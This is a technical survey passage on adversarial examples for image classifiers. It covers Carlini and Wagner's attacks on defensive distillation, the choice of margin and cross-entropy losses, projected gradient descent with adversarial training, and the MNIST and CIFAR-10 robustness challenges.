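The argument about sensitivity holds for fixed logits, but training changes the logits. If an ordinary network produces logits u, a network trained at temperature T gets the same probabilities, and the same training loss, by producing logits T·u, because softmax divides them by T. If the user then sets the temperature back to 1, softmax receives logits T times as large as u.

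Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits was 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the network distilled at T = 100.

Multiplying the logits in the example by 100 gives (500, 200, 0). The probabilities of the two wrong classes are then about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ and 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both as zero and the probability of the correct class as exactly 1. The derivative of p_i with respect to z_j is −p_i·p_j when i and j differ, and p_i(1 − p_i) when they are the same. With probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, all of these derivatives are zero, so an attack that computes its gradient through softmax cannot tell which way to change the input.

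An attack can still get a direction from the logits. The difference z₁ − z₂ has grown from 3 to 300, and its gradient with respect to the image has grown a hundredfold too. Rescaling the logits changes neither the estimated distance to the boundary nor the set of adversarial examples, as the first section explained.

Papernot and colleagues had taken the small gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother. At T = 100, the mean gradient amplitude was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. A saturated softmax would produce gradients this small even if the decision boundary had not moved.

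Whether a targeted attack fails also depends on how the program does the arithmetic. An attacker who wants class 2 minimises −log p₂, which is 300 in the example. Its exact gradient with respect to the logits is (1, −1, 0), the same as for z₁ − z₂. But a program that computes p₂ before taking the logarithm rounds p₂ and its slope to zero. Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure of the 2013 L-BFGS attack to this kind of rounding. L-BFGS worked again when they gave it a loss on the logits, so the optimiser did not cause the failure.

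Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already broken the defence once, with a smaller change. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, from July 2016, they modified the saliency-map attack to divide the logits by T before softmax and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the attack reached its target on 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

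Other failures are harder to explain. One version of the saliency-map attack uses the logits directly, so its gradients do not vanish, yet it also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner point out that this version treats all changes in the logits as equally important. It may reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises the logit of the least likely class by 15, even though the network remains very unlikely to predict that class. They argue that larger logits make this flaw worse. But multiplying all the logits by the same constant does not change how the attack ranks pixels, so the increase in scale cannot be the whole explanation. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work either, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

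### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner start from the targeted minimum-norm problem and use a function f to express the requirement that the classifier label x′ = x + δ as t. The value f(x′) must be zero or less exactly when x′ gets that label. They then minimise the distance plus c·f(x′), as described in the first section, and compare seven choices of f.

In the table below, u⁺ means max(u, 0), and softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u)) is a smooth version of u⁺. The maxima are over all classes i other than t. The results are for MNIST with randomly chosen target classes and the tanh method for the box constraint, explained later in this section. The average distance includes only successful attacks.

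| | Formula as printed | Average L2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 − (cross-entropy for t) | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | (max p_i − p_t)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f₃ | softplus(max p_i − p_t) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f₄ | (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
| f₅ | −log(2p_t − 2) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆ | (max z_i − z_t)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇ | softplus(max z_i − z_t) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

As printed, f₁ and f₅ do not meet the paper's own condition. The cross-entropy for t is −log p_t, so f₁ equals 1 + log p_t. This is zero or less when p_t is at most 0.37, and minimising it would make class t less likely. In f₅, the number inside the logarithm is never positive, so f₅ has no real value for any probability. Carlini and Wagner report results for both, and a reader can't tell from the printed formulas which functions produced them. (The condition also fails for f₄, though less badly. With three or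 more classes, t can win with a probability below 0.5.)

The margin loss on the logits, f₆, has the smallest average distance among the objectives that always succeed, though f₇ and f₅ are only slightly worse. f₂ has a lower average, 3.22, but it fails on more than half of the attempts, and that average probably leaves out the harder ones. When the attacker has to reach the most difficult target class, f₂, f₃ and f₄ succeed only 17% to 24% of the time.

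Carlini and Wagner write that cross-entropy was the worst objective, and that the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. In the table, however, the distance for cross-entropy (f₁) is only about 25% larger than for f₆, and f₁ never fails. Elsewhere in their results, f₄ and f₆ do differ by a factor of three, with average distances of 6.52 and 2.18 for the easiest target class and another method of handling the box constraint.

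Carlini and Wagner attribute the weakness of f₁ and f₄ to the penalty weight c. They found that z_t rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so p_t follows an S-shaped curve. In a two-class network where z_t starts 14 below the other logit, p_t initially rises at a rate of only about 0.0000008 per unit of gap closed, compared with 0.25 at the boundary. To move away from the original image, the attacker needs a c large enough to make up for the flat start, but near the boundary the same c is about 300,000 times too large. In their experiments, the average c for f₄ was around a million.

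This explains f₄ convincingly, and it should also apply to f₂ and f₃, since they use bare probabilities too. It does not apply to cross-entropy, because taking the logarithm of p_t cancels the tiny factor. The slope of −log p_t is therefore close to 1 at the start and shrinks as t becomes the most probable class. The success rates are consistent with this explanation. Every objective whose formula contains the logits or a logarithm succeeded on all attempts, while the three that use bare probabilities failed on about half.

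### Why the loss stops at zero

The linear example from the first section shows what the cut-off in f₆ does. With the squared distance, and without the box constraint, the attacker chooses the length s of the perturbation to minimise

s² + c · max(2 − 5s, 0)

The best s reaches the boundary, at 0.4, when c is 0.16. Beyond the boundary only the s² term remains, so every larger c gives the same minimum distance.

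| c | Margin loss with cut-off | Margin loss without cut-off | Cross-entropy for t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 (fails) | 0.25 (fails) | 0.19 (fails) |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 (fails) |
| 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 25 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 250 | 1.43 |

Without the cut-off, the loss keeps falling as t's lead grows, and the perturbation grows in proportion to c. Cross-entropy flattens out beyond the boundary but never reaches zero, so minimising it also makes the error more confident than necessary. The attack finds the minimum with cross-entropy only at c = 0.32. Xu and colleagues prefer the margin loss for the same reason, since the optimiser has only the distance left to reduce once the label is t.

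The cut-off makes the attack less sensitive to c, but an attacker who searches carefully for c can do almost as well without it. That would explain why f₇, which has no cut-off, gave results so close to those of f₆ in the experiment. The larger benefit over f₂, f₃ and f₄ comes from using the logits.

In a real network, a very large c leads to larger perturbations even with the cut-off. The distance term then has little effect on the first steps, which follow the direction that lowers f fastest and may cross a distant part of a curved boundary. The distance term can later pull the image back towards the original, but gradient descent may settle at a local minimum on that part of the boundary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner ran f₆ with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but with larger perturbations.

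They therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. On 70% of attempts, this gave a distance within 5% of the best they found with any c, and on 98% it was within 30%.

### The complete L2 attack

The attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with x′_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

where f is the margin loss

f(x′) = max( (max over i ≠ t of z_i) − z_t , −κ )

The attacker optimises over w instead of over the image. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every x′_i lies between 0 and 1 for any w_i, which satisfies the box constraint automatically. A pixel value of 0.1 corresponds to w_i = −1.10, and lowering w_i further brings the pixel closer to 0 but never below it.

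Carlini and Wagner had two reasons to avoid clipping pixels to the valid range. Clipping after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. If the clipping is done inside f instead, the gradient of f is zero for any pixel that has moved far outside the range, so it gives no indication that moving the pixel back would help.

The tanh method can cause a milder form of the same problem. A small change in w_i changes a pixel of value v by 2v(1 − v) times as much, a factor of 0.5 for mid-grey but 0.02 for a pixel of value 0.01. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, where this factor is small. In the comparison with f₆, clipping after every step gave an average distance of 3.41, slightly better than 3.47 with tanh, while clipping inside f gave 4.11.

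For a given c, the attacker minimises the objective with Adam, a form of gradient descent that uses momentum and adapts the step size for each coordinate. Ordinary gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer. The attacker chooses c by binary search, trying a smaller value if the attack succeeds and a larger one if it fails. In the comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 Adam steps in each. That was more steps than they needed, because in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps.

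Gradient descent can still end in a local minimum. To reduce this risk, the attacker starts from several random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

Carlini and Wagner set κ, the lead that t has to reach, to 0 when they wanted the smallest perturbation. In the linear example, the required length is (2 + κ)/5, so raising κ from 0 to 1 lengthens the perturbation from 0.4 to 0.6. This setting is named "confidence" in the software library CleverHans, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. The effect of a given κ depends on the size of the network's logits. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, a lead of 40 corresponds to a lead of only 0.4 in the original network. An attack from 2020 rescales the margin loss to remove this dependence.

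The last step is to turn the result into an image file, whose pixels can take only 256 brightness values, so Carlini and Wagner round each value to the nearest permitted one. When the perturbation is very small, rounding can undo the attack. They then change one pixel at a time until the image has the target label again, and this repair never failed. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored rounding, which matters little when every pixel changes by a tenth of the range.

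### Changing few pixels, or many pixels slightly

The L2 attack works because the squared distance has a useful gradient everywhere. The L0 norm has no useful gradient, since it does not depend on how much a pixel changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore reduce the L0 norm by elimination. They run the L2 attack, estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering f, and permanently undo the change that contributed least. They repeat this on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time, until the L2 attack no longer succeeds. The saliency-map attack instead starts with an empty set of pixels and adds to it.

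Freezing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but the final perturbations then altered 1.5 times as many pixels. A small change to an influential pixel can matter more than a large change to a less influential one.

The L∞ norm does have a gradient at most points, but the gradient concerns only the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499. Gradient descent reduces the larger change and is free to increase the other, which then becomes the largest, and the process can go back and forth without progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

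minimise c · f(x + δ) + sum over i of (δ_i − τ)⁺

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below it, Carlini and Wagner multiply it by 0.9 and solve the problem again. Reaching 0.16, the average for MNIST, takes about 17 reductions. For both the L0 and the L∞ attack, c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds.

### Results on ordinary and distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using the same architectures as the distillation team and a temperature of 100. All three attacks succeeded on every image, with or without the defence. These are the average distances for random target classes:

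| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The L0 attack broke the defence with fewer changes, on average, than the limit of 112 that the distillation team had set. Even for the hardest target classes, it changed an average of 36 pixels on the distilled MNIST network and 29 on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. Each CIFAR-10 pixel has three colour values, so 29 pixels amount to at most 87 changes.

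Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which is fair for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, distillation raised the average L2 distance by about 80%, to 0.60, and the L∞ distance by a similar factor. The perturbations were still tiny, since an L2 norm of 0.60 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.8 of the 255 brightness steps.

Carlini and Wagner trained networks on MNIST at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the average L2 distance of their adversarial examples. If a high temperature provided real protection, the distance should have increased with temperature. The saliency-map attack did fail more often as the temperature rose over this range, as the distillation team had reported.

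The attacks also improved on earlier ones against ordinary networks. For the easiest target class, the average L2 distance was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. For untargeted attacks on Inception v3, the average was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The L0 attack was the first published L0 method to make a network assign chosen labels to ImageNet images, and it changed an average of 410 of an image's 89,401 pixels.

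The new attack's advantage was smaller in L∞. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the basic iterative method needed a perturbation of 0.014, against 0.013 for the new attack. With the easiest target, the basic iterative method needed less (0.0078 against 0.0092), which is an exception to the claim that the new attacks always find closer examples. Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an ImageNet picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, where the L∞ distance was 0.004, or one brightness step, but not for the least likely label, where it was 0.01, or about two and a half steps.

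On MNIST with random targets, the average L2 distance for f₆ is 3.47 in the paper's comparison of objectives but 1.76 in the final attack, which uses the same loss. The paper does not explain the difference.

The smaller distances take longer to find. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none takes more than a few minutes per image. An attacker can cut most of this running time by fixing c, at the risk of a larger perturbation or a failed attack.

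### Attacking without the defended network's gradients

A defender might find another way to hide the gradients, one that also affects the logits. Carlini and Wagner therefore propose a second test that doesn't use the defended network's gradients. The attacker computes adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tries them on the defended one.

Minimal perturbations often fail to transfer, which is why Szegedy's team had amplified theirs in 2013. Raising κ is a more systematic way to get a confident error, because the optimiser searches for the smallest perturbation that achieves the required lead.

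Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training images. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20 and then stayed near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, the share still reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. A higher κ also requires a larger perturbation, so this result shows that an attacker without access to the distilled network can cross its decision boundary, but not how close that boundary is.

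### The hinge loss in reverse

The margin loss has a predecessor in the theory of support vector machines. A two-class SVM is trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. The loss is zero once the classifier is right by a margin of at least 1. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, generalised the margin to several classes so that they could train a single classifier for all of them. *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* (2019) gives their loss as

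max( 0 , 1 + (max over i ≠ y of z_i) − z_y )

Replacing the correct class y with the target t, and 1 with κ, gives the attack loss plus the constant κ, which does not affect the best perturbation. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class leads by 1, while the attack adjusts the image so that the target leads by κ. The shared form does not prove influence, since Carlini and Wagner do not cite Crammer and Singer and present f₆ as the function that performed best in an experiment. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), which extends the attack to images with several labels, uses the older name, hinge loss, for the penalty.

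*Multi-class Support Vector Machine with Maximizing Minimum Margin* (2023) explains that Weston and Watkins's multi-class hinge loss adds up the violations of all the wrong classes, whereas Crammer and Singer's counts only the largest. Anil, Lucas and Grosse use the summed version to defend networks in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019). They limit how fast the logits can change with the input, so that a large enough margin guarantees no perturbation within the budget can change the label. The constant κ in their loss sets the target margin for training.

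*On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* notes that Crammer and Singer's loss is inconsistent, so minimising it in training may not produce the classifier with the fewest errors, even with unlimited data. This does not affect an attack, because the classifier is fixed and the loss only has to reach its threshold when the label changes.

Cross-entropy is closely related to the hinge loss. *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* (2026) smooths Crammer and Singer's loss by replacing the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. If the required margin of 1 becomes 0 and the smoothing constant is 1, the result is exactly the cross-entropy formula from the first section. The bound on the smoothing error then becomes

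0 ≤ −log p_y − max(0, −m) ≤ log K

For ten classes, log K is about 2.3, which is a large difference when the logits are around 1 but negligible when they are in the hundreds. Cross-entropy on a distilled network's logits is therefore practically a hinge with its corner at the decision boundary. An untargeted attacker tries to increase the cross-entropy of the correct class, but that hinge is flat wherever the classifier is right, which is where the attack starts, whereas the margin loss for a target t is flat only after the attack has succeeded.

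### Gradient masking

The distillation team accepted that attackers could evade the defence. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) attribute the success of the new attacks to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors. The neural networks that detected PDF malware in 2013 had shown a similar effect, though nobody had designed them as a defence. With defensive distillation, researchers could trace how the training method produced large logits, which caused gradients to round to zero while adversarial examples remained nearby.

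Papernot and McDaniel also proposed a repaired version of defensive distillation. It keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs. To decide which training images should partly belong to this class, they run the first network many times with random units switched off and measure how much its logits vary. On MNIST, the new network resisted many perturbations with an L2 norm below 4, but an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Adversarial examples from surrogates produced error rates similar to those under direct attack. This is some evidence against gradient masking, though they describe their evaluation as preliminary.

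Undistilled networks can also have large logits. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, examined ordinary image classifiers and found that many of the images on which the fast gradient sign method failed had a cross-entropy below 10⁻⁸. To get a usable gradient, they tried either dividing the logits by a constant or targeting the second most likely class. The second method generally worked better in white-box attacks, as expected from the hinge picture, because it moves the attacker from the flat side of the loss to the sloping side.

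One of Lee and Chandrakasan's CIFAR-10 networks still classified 28.7% of test images correctly after a sign step with ε = 4/255. When they attacked those images again with the new target, accuracy fell to 9.9%. With an iterated attack, it fell from 6.3% to 0.1%, even though they had allowed the standard version as many attempts. In another CIFAR-10 network, trained without weight decay, the correction lowered accuracy under the sign step by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when weight decay was used. Even a routine training choice can therefore affect how robust a network appears when the attacker uses cross-entropy.

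## Projected gradient descent and adversarial training, 2017

Attackers broke defensive distillation within a year. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues then looked for a defence that would not depend on which attacks were already known, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They fixed the set of perturbations that a network should withstand, then trained the network against the most damaging ones they could find in that set. Their search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), became the most popular way to test defences.

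### One formula for attack and defence

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each input first:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over inputs and labels from the data distribution, L is the cross-entropy loss, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, in this case all δ with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget problem from the first section, and the outer minimisation trains the network. Mądry and colleagues call the combined problem a saddle-point problem, and training a network this way is called adversarial training.

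A low enough value of this objective would rule out successful attacks on most inputs. If the largest cross-entropy within the budget is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half at every permitted point, so no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label. If the largest loss averages 0.07 over all images, at most about 10% of them can reach 0.69, so robust accuracy is at least about 90%. These bounds require the true maximum loss, and an attack may stop at a smaller one, so a low loss under attack is not enough to prove robustness.

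The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1940s, looking for decision rules that minimise the maximum risk, and robust optimisation later grew into a field of its own. In 2015, Ruitong Huang's and Uri Shaham's teams both applied the idea to adversarial training, but with one-step attacks based on a linear approximation. Shaham's team reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but tested only with the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which would defeat any classifier.

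### Training on the attacked images

To lower the outer objective, the trainer needs the gradient of the maximum with respect to the weights. A result called Danskin's theorem supplies it. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, the gradient equals that of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed. The best perturbation shifts as the weights change, but this shift adds nothing to the gradient. Training therefore repeats three steps:

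1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image, using the current weights.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and the attack finds only local maxima. The appendix also states that when several perturbations tie for the maximum, training on any one of them lowers the worst loss, which is not always true. Suppose a network has one weight θ, and two perturbations give losses of 1 + θ and 1 − θ. At θ = 0 both losses are 1. Training on the first perturbation makes θ negative, which raises the second loss above 1. In the experiments, the loss under attack fell steadily during training, which supports the method better than the theorem does.

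### The attack, step by step

For an image x with label y, a budget ε in L∞ and a step size α, PGD works as follows:

1. Start at a random point x⁰ within the budget.
2. Take a sign step from the current point: u = xᵏ + α · sign(∇L(xᵏ, y)).
3. Project u onto the permitted set by clipping each coordinate to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, and then to the range from 0 to 1. The result is xᵏ⁺¹.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
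5. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

The method is called projected gradient descent, although the attacker increases the loss. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors had already alternated gradient steps with projections, and the basic iterative method of 2016 took the same gradient-sign steps as projected gradient descent but started from the unaltered image. Mądry and colleagues added a random start and restarts to the basic iterative method.

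The linear example from the first section, with weights (3, −4), input (0.1, 0.5) and margin 2, illustrates projection. The loss rises when the first coordinate falls and the second rises. Let ε = 0.3 and α = 0.2, with a random start at (0.15, 0.65).

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| After the sign step | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| Permitted range | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
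| After the projection | 0 | 0.8 |

The box constraint stops the first coordinate and the budget stops the second. The margin is now 0.5, and further steps end at the same corner, so the attack fails. The failure is correct here because the smallest L∞ perturbation that changes the label has size 0.425, which exceeds the budget.

In L2, each step has length α in the direction of the gradient g, and the projection shortens the perturbation if it has become too long:

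u = xᵏ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

xᵏ⁺¹ = x + (u − x) · min(1, ε / ‖u − x‖₂)

With the same start, ε and α, the step leads to (0.03, 0.81). This is 0.318 from the original input x, so the projection multiplies the perturbation by 0.944 and returns (0.034, 0.793). If the result lay outside the box, the attacker could clip it afterwards. Clipping brings the point closer to x, so the perturbation stays within the budget, though the result may not be the nearest permitted point.

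For training on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Neither attack can move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other, which would take 60 steps on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10.

### A hundred thousand starts

The loss has many local maxima within the permitted set of perturbations, and PGD might stop at one where the loss is relatively low. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered closely, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, so PGD was evidently finding many different local maxima with similar losses.

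From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies on gradients, would find much better maxima than PGD, although they accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist. If so, training against PGD would protect a network against all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system need only withstand attackers with limited computing power.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, despite its 100,000 starts. Random starts sample the permitted set by volume, and a region that spans 98% of the permitted range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels fills only 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of that volume, or about one part in 7.6 million. If starts in such a region led to a much higher peak, 100,000 random starts would probably all miss the region.

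Attacks that reach similar losses can still produce different labels. The adversarially trained MNIST network classified 91.8% of images correctly under 100 steps of PGD from one start, and 89.3% when the attack used 20 starts. The attack's success therefore depended on its starting point for at least 2.5% of the images.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, describe how this can happen even with a linear classifier. Suppose that moving an input to the right raises the score of one wrong class, but never above that of the correct class within the budget, while moving it to the left lets another wrong class overtake the correct one. An attacker who starts on the right and maximises the highest-scoring wrong class keeps moving right and misses the adversarial example on the left. Gowal and colleagues' method, MultiTargeted,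 avoids this by attacking each wrong class separately, maximising z_j − z_y for one class j at a time. They simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, whereas MultiTargeted always does for linear classifiers.

They then attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Ordinary PGD with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts reduced accuracy to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted with the same number of gradient computations reduced it to 44.05%. The difference is 46 of the 10,000 test images, so the conjecture was nearly right for this network. It was further off for another robustly trained CIFAR-10 network in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), where PGD reduced accuracy to 47.14% with cross-entropy and 46.62% with the margin loss, but to 44.56%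 with both losses in the same run. These runs started from the unaltered image, so random restarts might have narrowed the gap.

On MNIST, an attack without gradients did better than a gradient attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran an improved version of PGD on cross-entropy for 100 steps, and the network still classified 90.57% of the images correctly. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores, lowered this to 88.56%. The comparison is uneven because Square Attack had 5,000 queries per image, and Gowal and colleagues reached 88.21% with ordinary PGD by restarting it 1,800 times.

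Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against every attack. Croce and Hein cite such a bound for another MNIST network, whose designers trained it to make proofs possible. At ε = 0.3, the proof guarantees 93.32% accuracy and Croce and Hein's attacks reduce accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these figures. The experiments with PGD restarts give only an upper bound.

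### The robust accuracies

The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave these accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 93.2% (40 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, margin loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
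| PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Without adversarial training, the same CIFAR-10 architecture classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the attack used. When Mądry and colleagues trained this architecture on sign-step images, the network correctly classified 95.1% of new sign-step images and 90.3% of unaltered ones, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%. It had learned to recognise the narrow set of images that the sign step produces. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had tested their adversarially trained MNIST network with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so their improvement may have been partly due to the same effect. For small perturbation budgets,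 where the loss is closer to linear, the sign step produces nearly the same images as PGD and is a reasonable choice for training. In their 2018 lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues nevertheless strongly discourage using it for either attack or defence.

Robustness also requires a larger network. A straight line may separate two sets of points, but separating the squares of permitted perturbations around them can require a much more complicated boundary. The smallest MNIST network, with two and four filters in its convolutional layers, could learn to classify the digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD it gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

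The MNIST network relied on thresholding its input pixels. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer had any effect, and each scaled the pixels, subtracted a constant and set negative results to zero. At ε = 0.3 a blank pixel can rise to at most 0.3 and a fully inked one can fall no lower than 0.7, so a threshold between these values removes most of the perturbation. Photographs have pixels of every brightness, which may be one reason CIFAR-10 is so much harder. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

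A threshold also makes the gradient zero for any pixel below it, even when raising that pixel further would help the attack. This probably explains why restarts and random search helped so much on MNIST. It also casts some doubt on the network's good accuracy against L2 perturbations as large as 4.5, because Mądry and colleagues measured that accuracy with PGD. They note that perturbations of this size could confuse people as well.

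### Cross-entropy against the margin loss

Against adversarially trained networks, the margin loss was slightly weaker than cross-entropy on both datasets, even with ten more steps on CIFAR-10, although it had been stronger in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. Setting κ to 50 lowered the MNIST accuracy only from 94.0% to 93.9%. Adversarial training heavily penalises confident errors near the training images, which probably keeps the network's logits small enough to avoid the rounding that made cross-entropy attacks fail on distilled networks.

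On other networks, the margin loss gives the stronger attack. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, compared the two losses on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using 20 steps of PGD for each. The attack succeeded on 48.27% of images with cross-entropy and 49.13% with the margin loss. Attacking each wrong class separately raised the success rate to 51.36% but required more runs. For networks like these, trying every class seems to matter more than the choice between the two losses.

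### The public challenges

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited researchers to attack a network of this kind. They published the code and architecture but kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the organisers measured the network's accuracy on them. The best of these transfer attacks reduced accuracy to 92.76%. In October 2017 the organisers released the weights, and a white-box leaderboard followed. The initial accuracy on that leaderboard was 89.62%, under PGD with 50 restarts, and by August 2021 the best attack had reduced it to 88.00%.

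A second contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), used the same format. The best early transfer attack left the model with 63.39% accuracy. Once the weights were public, PGD with 20 steps and one start reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and ten restarts reduced it to 45.21%. Gowal and colleagues reached 44.03% in 2019, and Croce and Hein reached 44.04% in 2020 with a combination of four attacks.

Later attacks lowered the first white-box accuracy figures by 1.6 points on MNIST and 3 points on CIFAR-10, and restarts alone account for more than half of the CIFAR-10 drop. Several different attacks on Mądry and colleagues' networks gave results within a point of each other, which makes a large undiscovered weakness at these perturbation budgets unlikely. The accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still low for practical use, but RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since listed networks above 67%.

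### Why the fixed budget became the standard

Adversarial training needs an attack at every update. Seven gradient steps per image are practical, whereas Carlini and Wagner's search for a minimum distance takes thousands. Training a network for ε = 8/255 implies that it should withstand perturbations up to that size, so it is natural to test it there. The result is one percentage that readers can compare across papers, and contest organisers can check in seconds that no pixel has changed by more than the limit.

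That percentage does not measure how far each image is from the decision boundary. Suppose two networks, A and B, each classify ten test images correctly. In A, four images have a minimum distance of 7/255 and six have 9/255. In B, four have 1/255 and six have 30/255. Both networks have a robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255. At 6/255, A classifies all ten correctly and B only six, while at 10/255 A classifies none correctly and B still classifies six. A minimum-norm attack would reveal this difference if its estimates were close to the true distances. The size of PGD's perturbations would not, because PGD's objective does not favour perturbations smaller than the full budget.

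Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks at other budgets, and the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the 0.3 it was trained for, which the headline figure does not show. Biggio and Roli favour testing at increasing budgets. They sketch two hypothetical classifiers whose accuracy curves cross, so that the one that is more accurate on clean data is the worse choice under attack. MultiRobustBench later applied a similar idea to CIFAR-10 networks, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths each.

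## AutoAttack and the rescaled margin loss, from 2020 to today

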